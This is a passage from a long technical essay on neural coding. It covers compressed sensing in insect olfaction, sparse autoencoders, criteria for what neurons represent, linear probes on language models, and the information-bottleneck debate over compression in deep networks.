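This is lowest when p = 1/(K + 1), where the model needs about twice as many glomeruli as the theoretical minimum. For very sparse odours, the model made fewer errors than LASSO, a method closely related to basis pursuit, but LASSO did better when odours had more components.

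The model also tolerates damage well when it has glomeruli to spare. In one experiment, researchers genetically altered mice so that a single odorant activated half of their glomeruli, yet the mice could still detect other odours in its presence. In the model, glomeruli that are always active are useless, so the mouse is left with half the usual number. By the formula above, 500 working glomeruli would produce an average of only 0.06 false detections for an odour with 15 of 10,000 possible components. With 250, the average would be about 25.

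Zhang and Sharpee also predict that the share of glomeruli an odorant activates should match the share that connects to each neuron in the next layer. In fruit flies, an odorant activates about 9 per cent of glomeruli, and between 6.5 and 12.5 per cent connect to each neuron in the next layer. In locusts, both shares are about half. The matches are encouraging, but the formula for p would imply that locusts are adapted to single-component odours, which seems unlikely for an animal that feeds on plants.

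Krishnamurthy and colleagues took the measured responses of 24 types of fruit-fly receptor neuron to 110 odorants and modelled the response to a mixture as the sum of the responses to its components. More than 100 million mixtures of up to five of these odorants are possible, and a sparse-optimisation decoder recovered 67 per cent of such mixtures almost perfectly.

Randomly scrambling the response data did not change the decoder's performance, which was also close to its performance with an idealised random mixing matrix. The decoder did much worse when each simulated receptor responded to only five odorants, and setting the weak responses to zero also increased its errors. Broad, disordered tuning may therefore be useful, and not just a sign that receptors are imprecise.

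"Almost perfectly" may overstate the decoder's accuracy. The decoder succeeded if the average squared error in concentration was at most 0.01, and concentrations ranged from 0 to 2. If the average covers all 110 odorants, an estimate could miss one component of typical concentration and still count as a success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that their findings hold for other thresholds. Adding up responses is also a reasonable approximation only when the receptors are far from saturated.

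Saturation is a serious problem outdoors, where background odours can keep receptors highly active. In fruit flies, many receptor neurons adapt by becoming less sensitive roughly in proportion to the strength of the background. In *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding*, Kadakia and Emonet (2019) simulated 50 receptor types and 150 odorants, then used compressed sensing to decode a new odour against a background. A complex background made decoding almost impossible without adaptation, but adaptation made it much more reliable because the receptors could still respond differently to different odours.

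This decoder had to know the background, because adaptation changes the mixing matrix. It needed a memory of at least a quarter of a second, the time adaptation takes. Brette's objection, that only someone who knows how a code has changed can use the extra information, applies here. But adaptation can also help a simpler decoder that does not reconstruct the mixture. Kadakia and Emonet trained a linear classifier to identify odours from 2,500 simulated Kenyon cells, at concentrations that varied by a factor of 10,000. With 1,000 odours to choose from, it was right more than 85 per cent of the time with adaptation and 65 per cent without.

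In *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2025) adjusted the sensitivities of simulated receptors to maximise a substitute for the mutual information between odours and neural responses, which is hard to estimate directly. With 21 receptor types, as in a fruit-fly larva, the best sensitivities ranged over about six orders of magnitude, and most receptors responded to many odorants. Both results resemble measurements from real larvae. In a model of the adult fly with 60 receptor types, most receptors were also broadly tuned, but a few were narrowly tuned.

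Broad tuning therefore helps receptors preserve information, but this does not show that anything decodes it. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues add that the classical theorems are hard to apply to smell because they usually assume linear measurements, whereas real receptors' responses level off at high concentrations.

No one has proved that any brain performs this kind of decoding. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say they are not suggesting that flies reconstruct mixtures as their decoder does, and Kadakia and Emonet say it is unknown whether the fly's circuit uses compressed sensing. An animal may only need to tell food from danger, which requires far less information than listing every molecule.

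Zhang and Sharpee's model is closer to real anatomy, but each neuron in its second layer must connect to exactly the glomeruli that one odorant activates. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the real connections as apparently disordered. They propose that the expansion instead helps animals use small groups of neurons to learn which odours are good or bad. The evidence for compression in smell is therefore much stronger than that for decompression.

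### When nobody knows the mixing matrix

The main objection to applying these guarantees to trained networks is that they assume a known mixing matrix. Basis pursuit needs the matrix W to work out which combinations of features would produce the observed activity, but nobody has a list of a trained network's features or their directions.

Reading the variables back is harder for researchers than for the network. Training adjusts later layers together with earlier ones, so the later weights can come to fit the feature directions without anyone specifying those directions. A researcher has to infer both the directions and the feature values from the activity alone, a task known as dictionary learning.

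Sparse autoencoders are now a common tool for reading back more variables than neurons. The encoder computes a number for each learned direction, and training favours accurate reconstructions of the network's activity that use few nonzero numbers. If the network stores sparse features along fixed directions, one might hope that the learned directions match those directions.

An autoencoder's entries need not match the network's features, even if the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network has one feature for "animal" and another for "dog", and adds both directions whenever the input mentions a dog. An autoencoder could learn the two directions separately and use two entries for every dog. But it could also learn their sum as a single "dog" entry, which gives the same reconstruction and is sparser because only one entry is active. Researchers call this absorption, and it would leave the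 "animal" entry inactive for dogs even though the network's "animal" feature was active.

Shi and colleagues review several identifiability results, which specify when the true directions can be found, apart from their order, sign and scale. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that one variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers the true features if the activity comes from a particular statistical model. But in the settings that Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed, the best possible autoencoder finds the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that the training objective can have several different solutions, which helps explain absorption. A theorem that guarantees recovery applies to a real network only if the network meets its assumptions, or if its conclusion still holds when they are slightly wrong. Shi and colleagues stress that finding entries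 with recognisable meanings does not show that either condition is met.

Standard sparse autoencoders also have a limited encoder. Vompa points out that most of them take one weighted sum per feature and apply a threshold, so the bounds for linear decoders roughly hold for them too. An encoder that works in several steps can do better, for instance by finding the strongest feature, subtracting its contribution and repeating. Vompa compared such encoders with a standard one on two trained models, allowing 32 active features per input. On CLIP, a model that processes images, the standard autoencoder accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in the activity, and the one that subtracts features in turn accounted for 76 per cent.

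On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, both encoders reconstructed almost all the variance. But replacing the model's activity with the standard encoder's reconstruction increased its prediction error by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the subtracting encoder. A different method, which adjusted all the values together for 16 steps, did worse than the standard encoder, at 0.13, despite using more computation. Vompa attributes the subtracting encoder's advantage to the few very large values in the model's activity, which subtraction removes before they can distort the smaller ones.

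These scores measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activity, not whether it has found the right directions. When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true features and can compare the directions with them. For trained networks, they have to use indirect tests, such as whether a written description of an entry predicts when it will be active. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the network's own features.

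## Which variable does the activity encode?

Even a perfect reconstruction of a layer's activity doesn't determine which variables the activity encodes. The measures J and I don't determine this either, because we have to choose a variable before calculating them. If there is a right choice, it must depend on how the neurons respond across many conditions and on how the rest of the system uses their activity.

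### What the measures leave open

A change of units multiplies every value of J by the same number, but other changes of scale can affect J unevenly. The general form of Fisher information is

J(s) = E[(d/ds log p(r | s))²],

which measures how quickly the probabilities of the responses change per unit of s. Take the contrast of a grating, c, which is 0 for uniform grey and 1 for black and white stripes. A researcher could equally well use its logarithm, u = ln c. A small change in contrast changes u by 1/c times as much, so

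J(u) = c² J(c).

If J for contrast is 100 at a contrast of 0.2, J for log contrast is only 4. Both values predict the same success at telling two similar gratings apart, but the choice of variable can change which contrast the neurons seem to encode more precisely. If J for contrast falls to 25 at a contrast of 0.5, J for log contrast rises to 6.25, so the neurons look more precise at 0.2 when J is calculated for contrast and at 0.5 when it is calculated for log contrast.

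Mutual information avoids this problem because relabelling a variable's values doesn't change it. A neuron carries as many bits about contrast as about log contrast. But it carries just as many about a code number assigned at random to each contrast, so mutual information gives no reason to prefer contrast to the random code.

I also depends on which stimuli occur and how often, as in Brette's example of the sounds at one fixed loudness. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) cite a study of hearing in which a larger share of the variation in neurons' spikes carried information about the stimulus when the sounds had natural statistics. But they point out that researchers often have good reason to use unnatural stimuli. In nature, more objects tend to cover a larger area, so experiments on the sense of number use clouds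 of dots in which number, size and spacing vary as independently as possible.

### Ripe or red?

A decoder can predict two correlated variables even if the activity tracks only one of them. The dots address this general problem.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter looking for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. If the ripe apples are mostly red and the unripe ones mostly green, a neuron that responds only to colour will seem to track ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by including apples that are green even when ripe. The neuron's response will then still vary with colour among equally ripe apples, but carry no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour.

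They build a framework around four relations that such evidence can establish. Three have formulas, in which s is the feature under investigation, n is any other feature and r is the neural response:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains. I(n; r | s) is the information that the response carries about the other feature when s is held fixed, so invariance is 1 if the other feature makes no further difference to the response. All three measures range from 0 to 1. The remaining relation, functionality, is causal and holds if later processes use the information. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for it.

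The test with green ripe apples measures conditional sensitivity, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), the sensitivity to ripeness among apples of the same colour. Suppose that half the apples are red, and that 90 per cent of the red apples and 10 per cent of the green ones are ripe. The table compares these measures for four imaginary neurons, each either on or off. Sensitivity and specificity are equal here because each variable has an entropy of 1 bit.

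| The neuron's response | Sensitivity to ripeness | Sensitivity to colour | Sensitivity to ripeness, colour fixed | Invariance to colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches colour | 0.53 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches ripeness 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Matches colour 90% of the time | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Matches colour 60% of the time | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.99 |

The first two neurons have the same sensitivity to ripeness, although the first ignores ripeness altogether. Holding colour fixed separates them.

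Invariance is harder to interpret. The neuron in the last row responds only to colour, yet it scores 0.99 for invariance to colour because the formula divides by all the variability left once ripeness is fixed, which is mostly noise. A high score therefore means little unless the neuron is also clearly sensitive to ripeness when colour is fixed.

If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, conditional sensitivity would be zero divided by zero, and no recording made with those apples could show whether the activity encodes color or ripeness. The test also covers only the features included in it, and Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a relevant feature can make any of their measures misleading.

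Combinations of features add a further difficulty. Pohl and colleagues describe a neuron that, like the encrypted bit in the earlier example, is on when exactly one of two independent features is on. They conclude that the neuron represents whether the two features differ, because it is perfectly sensitive and specific to that variable but not sensitive to either feature alone.

This seems right for their neuron, but the same step works for any response without noise. If a variable is defined as the value of whatever function a neuron computes from its input, the neuron will be perfectly sensitive and specific to that variable. The best candidate for the earlier neuron, whose activity is one feature minus another, would be the difference, even if the next layer uses the two features separately. To avoid this result, a researcher has to restrict the list of candidates or look at what later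 stages do.

The framework explains what later visual areas contribute beyond the retina. Processing can't increase sensitivity to faces, but it can increase specificity and invariance, making activity depend more on which object is present and less on its position or lighting.

### Orientation, number and place

Pohl and colleagues apply the framework to three well-studied cases. Neurons in V1 respond to a grating's orientation and contrast, and to the spacing and position of its stripes. Some, called complex cells, respond to orientation regardless of the stripes' exact position. Changing the contrast raises or lowers a neuron's whole tuning curve without changing its preferred orientation, so a single neuron's firing rate mixes contrast and orientation. Berens and colleagues showed in 2012 that a decoder could still read orientation from a population's activity regardless of contrast.

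There is also evidence that the brain uses this activity. In one experiment, the activity of single V1 neurons predicted, slightly better than chance, which orientation monkeys reported, even on trials where the image had no orientation. Random fluctuations in V1 may therefore have caused the reports. But the monkeys' choices could instead have affected the V1 activity, since activity related to a choice can feed back into early visual areas.

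The evidence that the parietal cortex encodes number is more mixed. Firing rates there depend on how many items an animal sees, and drugs that silence the neurons stop monkeys from responding to number. Several studies found that the activity did not depend on simple visual properties, or on whether the items were seen or heard. But in an fMRI study by Harvey and colleagues, the number that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly changed with the size of the items. The activity may track a general quantity that mixes number with size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the population might carry both, and that later stages can read number on its own only when a task requires it.

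This proposal is plausible, but it means that the same neurons could represent number in one task and a mixed quantity in another, so the variable they encode would not be fixed.

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. They keep doing so when experimenters change individual sights, smells or sounds, which is good evidence that they don't simply track one of these cues. But "location" could mean position in the room or position relative to things in it. When experimenters moved the reward and landmarks, some cells' firing locations moved with them, while other cells kept responding to the same position in the room. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells associated with a reward location, and the animals behaved as if they were at that location. This shows that the cells affect behaviour and is consistent with their encoding place, but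 cells that encoded "near the reward" could have the same effect.

The problem is worse for variables that aren't in the outside world. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) apply the same four criteria to an observer's uncertainty. In one experiment they discuss, people had to locate the centre of a cloud of dots, and activity in the early visual cortex rose when the cloud was more spread out. The experimenters used the spread as a stand-in for uncertainty, so the activity might have tracked only the spread, much as the neuron in the apple example tracked colour. In another study, researchers decoded uncertainty on each trial from activity in the visual cortex, and their estimate predicted how uncertain people said they were. This is stronger evidence because it links the neural estimate to the person's own judgement.

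### What calling it a representation adds

Several critics think the framework requires too little. Sprevak and Fallon (2026) write in *Intro to the Symposium* that the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what representations explain and predict. Krakauer and Ramsey think the neural state could just as well be called a "causal mediator", meaning a link in the causal chain between stimulus and behaviour.

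When Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in the motion-sensitive area MT, monkeys more often reported motion in the direction those neurons respond to most strongly. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that MT functions as a representation of motion. But we could have predicted the same result knowing only that motion affects MT and that MT affects the report. Krakauer and Ramsey want stricter evidence about how higher-level computations "consume" the neural state.

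The objection is a good reason not to treat every causal effect on behaviour as proof of representation, but it is weaker when the question is which variable the activity encodes. A researcher who speaks only of causal mediators still has to find out whether a neuron links behaviour to ripeness or to colour, and would use the same apples to test this.

Ramsey has also complained that neuroscientists misuse the word "representation" for sensory neurons, partly because the neurons' states lack determinate content. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) defends the usage on practical grounds. A face affects the brain through a long chain of causes, and saying that neurons represent faces is a convenient way to justify studying the face and leaving out the steps in between. This concedes a good deal to the sceptical view, since the variable that neurons are said to represent then reflects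 what researchers want to explain.

Others doubt that correlations between neurons and stimuli are the right starting point. Sprevak and Fallon report that Kenneth Aizawa would let scientists infer unmeasured representations from the behaviour those representations would explain, as scientists do with other hidden causes. Kevin Mitchell would start with what is good or bad for the organism. The relevant variable could then be "danger" rather than a particular shape, although an animal may have to learn many shapes for each danger. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, accept leaving "representation" vague for now because, they argue, philosophy "cannot introduce precision where the evidence provides none".

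### Probes for the wrong concept

Researchers face the same problem when they train probes on language models. A probe is a decoder, usually linear, that predicts some property of the input from the model's activity. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which linear probes recovered parts of speech, names, places and times with high accuracy. In a related method, researchers give a model contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and find the direction that best separates the resulting activity. If the two sets of inputs also differ in some other way, the direction can reflect that difference too. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that one direction can entangle several concepts, and that the "truth" directions found so far don't always generalise.

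A probe can go wrong even when the model stores the concept. Suppose a model uses one direction to store whether a statement is true and a perpendicular direction to store whether it is familiar, meaning common in the training text. Each feature takes the value 1 or −1. The reading for truth includes Gaussian interference with a variance of 1, while the reading for familiarity is exact. In the researcher's data, half the statements are true, and truth and familiarity agree 90 per cent of the time.

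The best linear probe for truth gives a weight of 0.26 to the reading for truth and 0.59 to the reading for familiarity. It is right 91 per cent of the time on these data, but 56 per cent of the time on new data in which truth and familiarity are unrelated. A probe that used only the truth direction would be right 84 per cent of the time on both datasets, but training would not find it, because it does worse on the original data.

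The most direct control is to test the probe on statements that separate truth from familiarity, such as common misconceptions and obscure facts, just as a green ripe apple separates ripeness from redness. Training on balanced data is better still, since it would lead the probe to ignore familiarity.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and the probe has to learn the labels. If a probe does nearly as well on these as on parts of speech, its accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise words. A control task would not reveal that the truth probe detects familiarity instead of truth, because familiarity is a real property of the statements and not something the probe has memorised.

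Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others proposed in 2021, measures how much usable information the activity adds about a property when the probe already has a baseline, such as the identity of each word. With familiarity as the baseline, it would show how much the activity reveals about truth beyond what familiarity reveals. Like conditional sensitivity, it deals only with alternatives that the researcher can name and measure.

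### Features with more than one dimension

A probe that reads a single direction also assumes that the variable has only one dimension. Bartoszcze and colleagues distinguish the weak linear hypothesis, that some features lie along directions, from the strong one, that all features do. They find much more support for the weak version.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for exceptions. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that either vary independently or never occur together. If a model placed the four seasons at the corners of a square, and each season appeared equally often, the feature would be reducible in both ways. The horizontal and vertical positions would vary independently, so they could be treated as two one-dimensional features.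 If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, each season would lie on one axis, and the two axes would never be active together. The activity alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

When points are spread around a circle, the position along one axis limits the possible positions along the other, and both are usually nonzero at once, no matter how the axes are rotated. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search two older language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles.

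A circle suits calculations that wrap around. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, moving forward two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday. Engels and colleagues identified tasks like this in which models use the circles. They also altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results support treating each circle as a single unit in the calculation.

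These circles are another reason to doubt probes. A linear probe for "weekend" would succeed even if the model had no separate weekend feature, because a straight line can separate any run of consecutive days on the circle from the rest. There are 63 ways to divide the days into two groups, and a linear probe could learn the 21 in which each group is a run of consecutive days.

Geometry alone doesn't prove that there is one feature. Seven separate features, one for each day, could occupy the same seven points, much as small networks arrange features in pentagons. The order of the days and the arithmetic favour a single circular feature. If activity between two points represented an intermediate time, such as late on Monday, that would also favour a single feature. Engels and colleagues examined whether the days-of-the-week feature in Mistral 7B is continuous.

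### How far the system settles it

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that researchers choose among correlated variables for practical reasons. The activity of some neurons varies with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. In Egan's view, researchers can explain how an animal recognises faces using only the mathematical function the neurons compute, how they compute it and what their activity varies with. She calls the claim that the neurons represent faces a "gloss" that helps readers see why the research matters.

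Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies with a study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for shape, such as the positions of the hairline and eyes, and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of these numbers. In some cells the shape numbers had most of the weight, and in others the appearance numbers did. Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a weighted sum, so only their content distinguishes them.

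This does not decisively answer Egan, because one could count sums with different weights as different functions. Heemskerk objects that the weights mean nothing until one knows what the 50 numbers measure, but Egan's explanation already includes facts about what the cells' activity varies with.

A more useful reply is that the system itself limits the candidate variables, through two conditions from Heemskerk's rule, described earlier. First, the senses must be able to detect the variable. This rules out "grue", a philosopher's invention that applies to things seen before 2040 if they are green and to things seen later if they are blue, because a visual system without a clock cannot detect it. Second, later stages must be able to decode the variable. This counts against the randomly assigned code numbers for contrast, since a simple decoder may recover contrast easily but the code numbers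 hardly at all.

For the macaques, these conditions favour Chang and Tsao's technical measure of shape over "face", which Heemskerk accepts is only a gloss in their study. But the study mainly showed what researchers could decode from the cells. Heemskerk agrees that further tests are needed to establish whether the brain decodes the same variables.

Even then, other sets of shape axes would fit the responses equally well. Chang and Tsao obtained their 25 shape axes from a statistical analysis of 200 photographs, and rotating those axes and each cell's weights together would leave every response unchanged. The rotation also wouldn't change which cells respond mostly to shape and which respond mostly to appearance, so that division is better evidence about the brain than any particular axis.

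Heemskerk calls the remaining indeterminacy benign as long as the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena. That is reasonable for two sets of axes that describe the same faces, but truth and familiarity don't meet this condition, because they can agree on nearly every statement a researcher has collected and then differ on the next set. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, recommend studying representation in connection with generalisation and prediction, and cases like this are a good reason to do so. Researchers can test two candidate variables against each other if they predict different behaviour on new inputs, but nothing in the system's activity or behaviour could decide between variables that would agree on every input it could ever receive.

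## Can mutual information be measured in a deterministic network?

Choosing a variable is not always enough to get a meaningful figure in bits, because mutual information also depends on how finely the activity distinguishes the variable's values. Noise limits this precision in a brain, but most artificial networks have no noise. A long dispute over whether networks "compress" their inputs during training shows what can go wrong when researchers apply the measure anyway.

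### Fitting, then compressing

The dispute grew out of the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and others introduced in 1999 for summarising one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Let X be an input such as an image, Y its label and T a summary of X. The best summary minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with the cost of keeping a bit about the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each layer of a network as a summary of this kind.

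They also argued that a network must compress its input to generalise, or perform well on new inputs. With n training examples, the error in estimating a layer's information about the label is at most of order K/√n, where K is the layer's effective number of states, roughly 2 to the power I(X; T). This limit therefore halves with each bit of information about the input that the layer discards. But the limit describes the worst case, so a layer that discards nothing could still generalise well.

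Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities during training. Their network took 12 binary inputs, which can form 4,096 patterns, and gave a yes-or-no answer. Its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's activity with its bin number, and counted how often each combination occurred.

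The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period compression and attributed it to the randomness of the training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed that compression largely explained why the network could generalise. But when they trained the network on only 5 per cent of the patterns, compression also removed information about the label.

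### The effect of the bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues first presented their criticism in 2018 and published it in 2019 as *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the result with tanh, then trained the same network with ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. This network also generalised well, but its ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed it. They found the same difference in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

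A single neuron shows why the choice of activation function matters. Suppose the neuron receives one of eight equally likely inputs (−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4), multiplies it by a weight, and applies either tanh or a ReLU. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between the input and the neuron's activity, for two bin widths and for the exact activity.

| Weight | tanh, bins of 0.1 | tanh, bins of 0.001 | tanh, exact | ReLU, bins of 0.1 | ReLU, exact |
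|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.81 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With the wider bins, the measured mutual information for tanh rises as the weight grows, then falls as the activities crowd into the bins nearest −1 and 1. The exact tanh activity distinguishes all eight inputs at every weight. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activities keep spreading out as the weight grows. It carries only 2 bits because it outputs zero for all four negative inputs.

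Networks usually start training with small weights. Saxe and colleagues point out that tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so the weights have to grow before the network can compute anything non-linear. A tanh network therefore tends to show the same rise and fall in measured information. When they spaced the bins more closely near −1 and 1, the compression disappeared from most layers of the same network.

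They also tested whether random batches cause compression. Networks trained on all the examples at once, with no randomness in the updates, compressed just as much. Compression and generalisation also did not always occur together. Some tanh networks compressed their inputs while performing worse and worse on new examples, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

A network can still discard particular information. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs even though its total information about the input did not fall. This happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the loss of task-irrelevant information.

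### Infinite or constant

The deeper problem is that the exact mutual information usually can't be used to study training. Suppose the input is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a neuron's activity is a smooth one-to-one function of it. Measuring the activity finely enough to place the input in one of 1,000 equal intervals provides about 10 bits, and a million intervals provide about 20. Without noise, finer measurements keep adding information without limit, so the mutual information is infinite. In a noisy neuron, measurements much finer than the noise add almost nothing, so the information levels off.

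The result is different but no more useful if the input is one of n equally likely examples. The mutual information is

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X).

The second term is zero, because the input fully determines the activity. If every example produces a different pattern of activity, the first term is log₂ n, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 input patterns and 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, with functions such as tanh, almost any choice of weights gives every example a different pattern. This holds even if later layers have fewer neurons, because tiny differences in activity can distinguish the examples. The fluctuations in the earlier studies therefore came from the estimates, not from the mutual information itself.

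The information about the label is constant too. If a layer gives every example its own pattern, the pattern identifies the example, so the layer carries everything the input reveals about the label. The same holds for any feature of the input, such as whether a text is in French. A layer with random weights would score as highly as a trained one. This is consistent with the permissive view of information, but it makes mutual information useless for finding out what a network has learned.

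The exact figure is informative only when a layer gives different inputs the same activity. The earlier neuron whose activity is one feature minus another does this when the features cancel, and a single ReLU does it for negative inputs. But a layer of ReLUs merges two inputs only if every neuron responds to them identically. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, report that ReLU networks have similar problems to tanh networks.

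Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of the problem. In a section on the "crucial role of noise", they explained that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a very complicated one, and proposed treating the network's outputs as probabilities. But their network did not add noise to its hidden layers or sort its activity into bins.

Researchers have also built invertible networks, in which every layer preserves enough information to reconstruct the input, and these performed as well as the best networks of their time (Alomrani, 2021, *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*). This is good evidence that a network can generalise without losing information about its input.

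### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron during and after training. Saxe and colleagues had added noise only when calculating the information. That noise never reaches the next layer, so a later layer can appear to carry more information about the input than an earlier one, which is impossible in the network itself.

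One of their examples has a single tanh neuron and four inputs. Three (−3, −1 and 1) share a label, and the fourth (3) has another. Early in training, the neuron's outputs for the four inputs move apart. Later, the three with the same label merge near −1. If the noise is small compared with the gaps, the neuron carries up to 2 bits while all four outputs are separate, 1.5 bits after two have merged and 0.81 bits after the third joins.

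With enough noise, however, the three activities can never all be told apart, and the information only rises as the two labels separate. The same training can therefore show compression at one noise level and none at another.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that compression in larger noisy networks also came from clustering, in which inputs with the same label produce increasingly similar activity. Noiseless networks formed clusters too, and binning had been measuring this clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore observed a real change in how close together their network's activities were, not a change in mutual information.

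The saturation Saxe and colleagues described is only one cause of clustering, since Goldfeld and colleagues also observed compression in a linear network. Compression was only weakly linked to generalisation. A tanh network that compressed its inputs classified 97 per cent of new examples correctly, while a version with restricted weights classified 98 per cent correctly with barely any compression.

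Binning can also miss clustering. In a network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron, but almost every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern in every layer. With two bins each, 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, far more than the number of images. Goldfeld and colleagues found the clusters by measuring the distances between activities instead.

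### Other ways to choose the resolution

A fixed amount of noise creates a problem of its own, which Saxe and colleagues illustrate with two linear neurons in a row. The first multiplies the input x by w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and a researcher adds noise with variance σ² to the first neuron's activity, the information is

I = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/σ²).

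When w₁ and σ are both 1, the mutual information is 0.5 bits. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten doesn't change the network's output, but it raises the mutual information to 3.3 bits.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this by adjusting the noise to the largest activity in each layer at each stage of training. They also tried bins with edges that moved to keep the same number of distinct activity values in each bin. Saxe and colleagues had used one set of bins for a whole ReLU network. The largest activities in different layers can differ by a factor of 100, so in some layers nearly all the activity fell into the lowest bin.

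With the adaptive methods, some ReLU networks compressed their inputs and others did not, depending only on their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 networks, the rises and falls mostly cancelled out. Penalising large weights led to clear compression. Only compression in the output layer was associated with better generalisation. These results show that ReLUs don't prevent compression. However, because the adaptive methods move the bins, a change in the estimate may come from the bins as well as from the activity.

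Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, rounded every neuron's activity to one of 256 levels during training. This made the resolution part of the network, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed its input in both the tanh and ReLU networks. The only hidden layer to do so was the last one in the tanh network.

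Lorenzen and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST. One with a hidden layer of only two neurons showed slight compression but reached only about 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95 per cent, but nearly all their layers stayed at the maximum information throughout training. Even with rounding, these layers had too many possible states to lose much information. The researchers conclude that the exact measure is of limited use for analysing such networks.

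Another approach is to reduce the dimension of the data before estimating mutual information. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, added a little noise to each layer of an MNIST network, then reduced each image and each layer's activity to four numbers. They found several short periods of fitting and compression, but no clear long phase of compression. The first period of compression began when the network's errors started to fall faster, whereas the original theory placed compression after most of the fitting.

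Reducing the data can discard the information a researcher wants to measure. Butakov and colleagues prove that even the best possible summary for reconstructing the data can lose all the information about another variable. For example, if a layer's largest variations reflect brightness and a much smaller one reflects which digit is present, a summary that keeps only the largest variations will miss the digit. Their method did well on artificial images with known mutual information, but those images varied in only a few simple ways.

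The dispute is unresolved. Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh activations. In 2020, Alexander Alemi and one of the original theory's proponents found none in infinitely wide networks. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), also describes the results as inconsistent.

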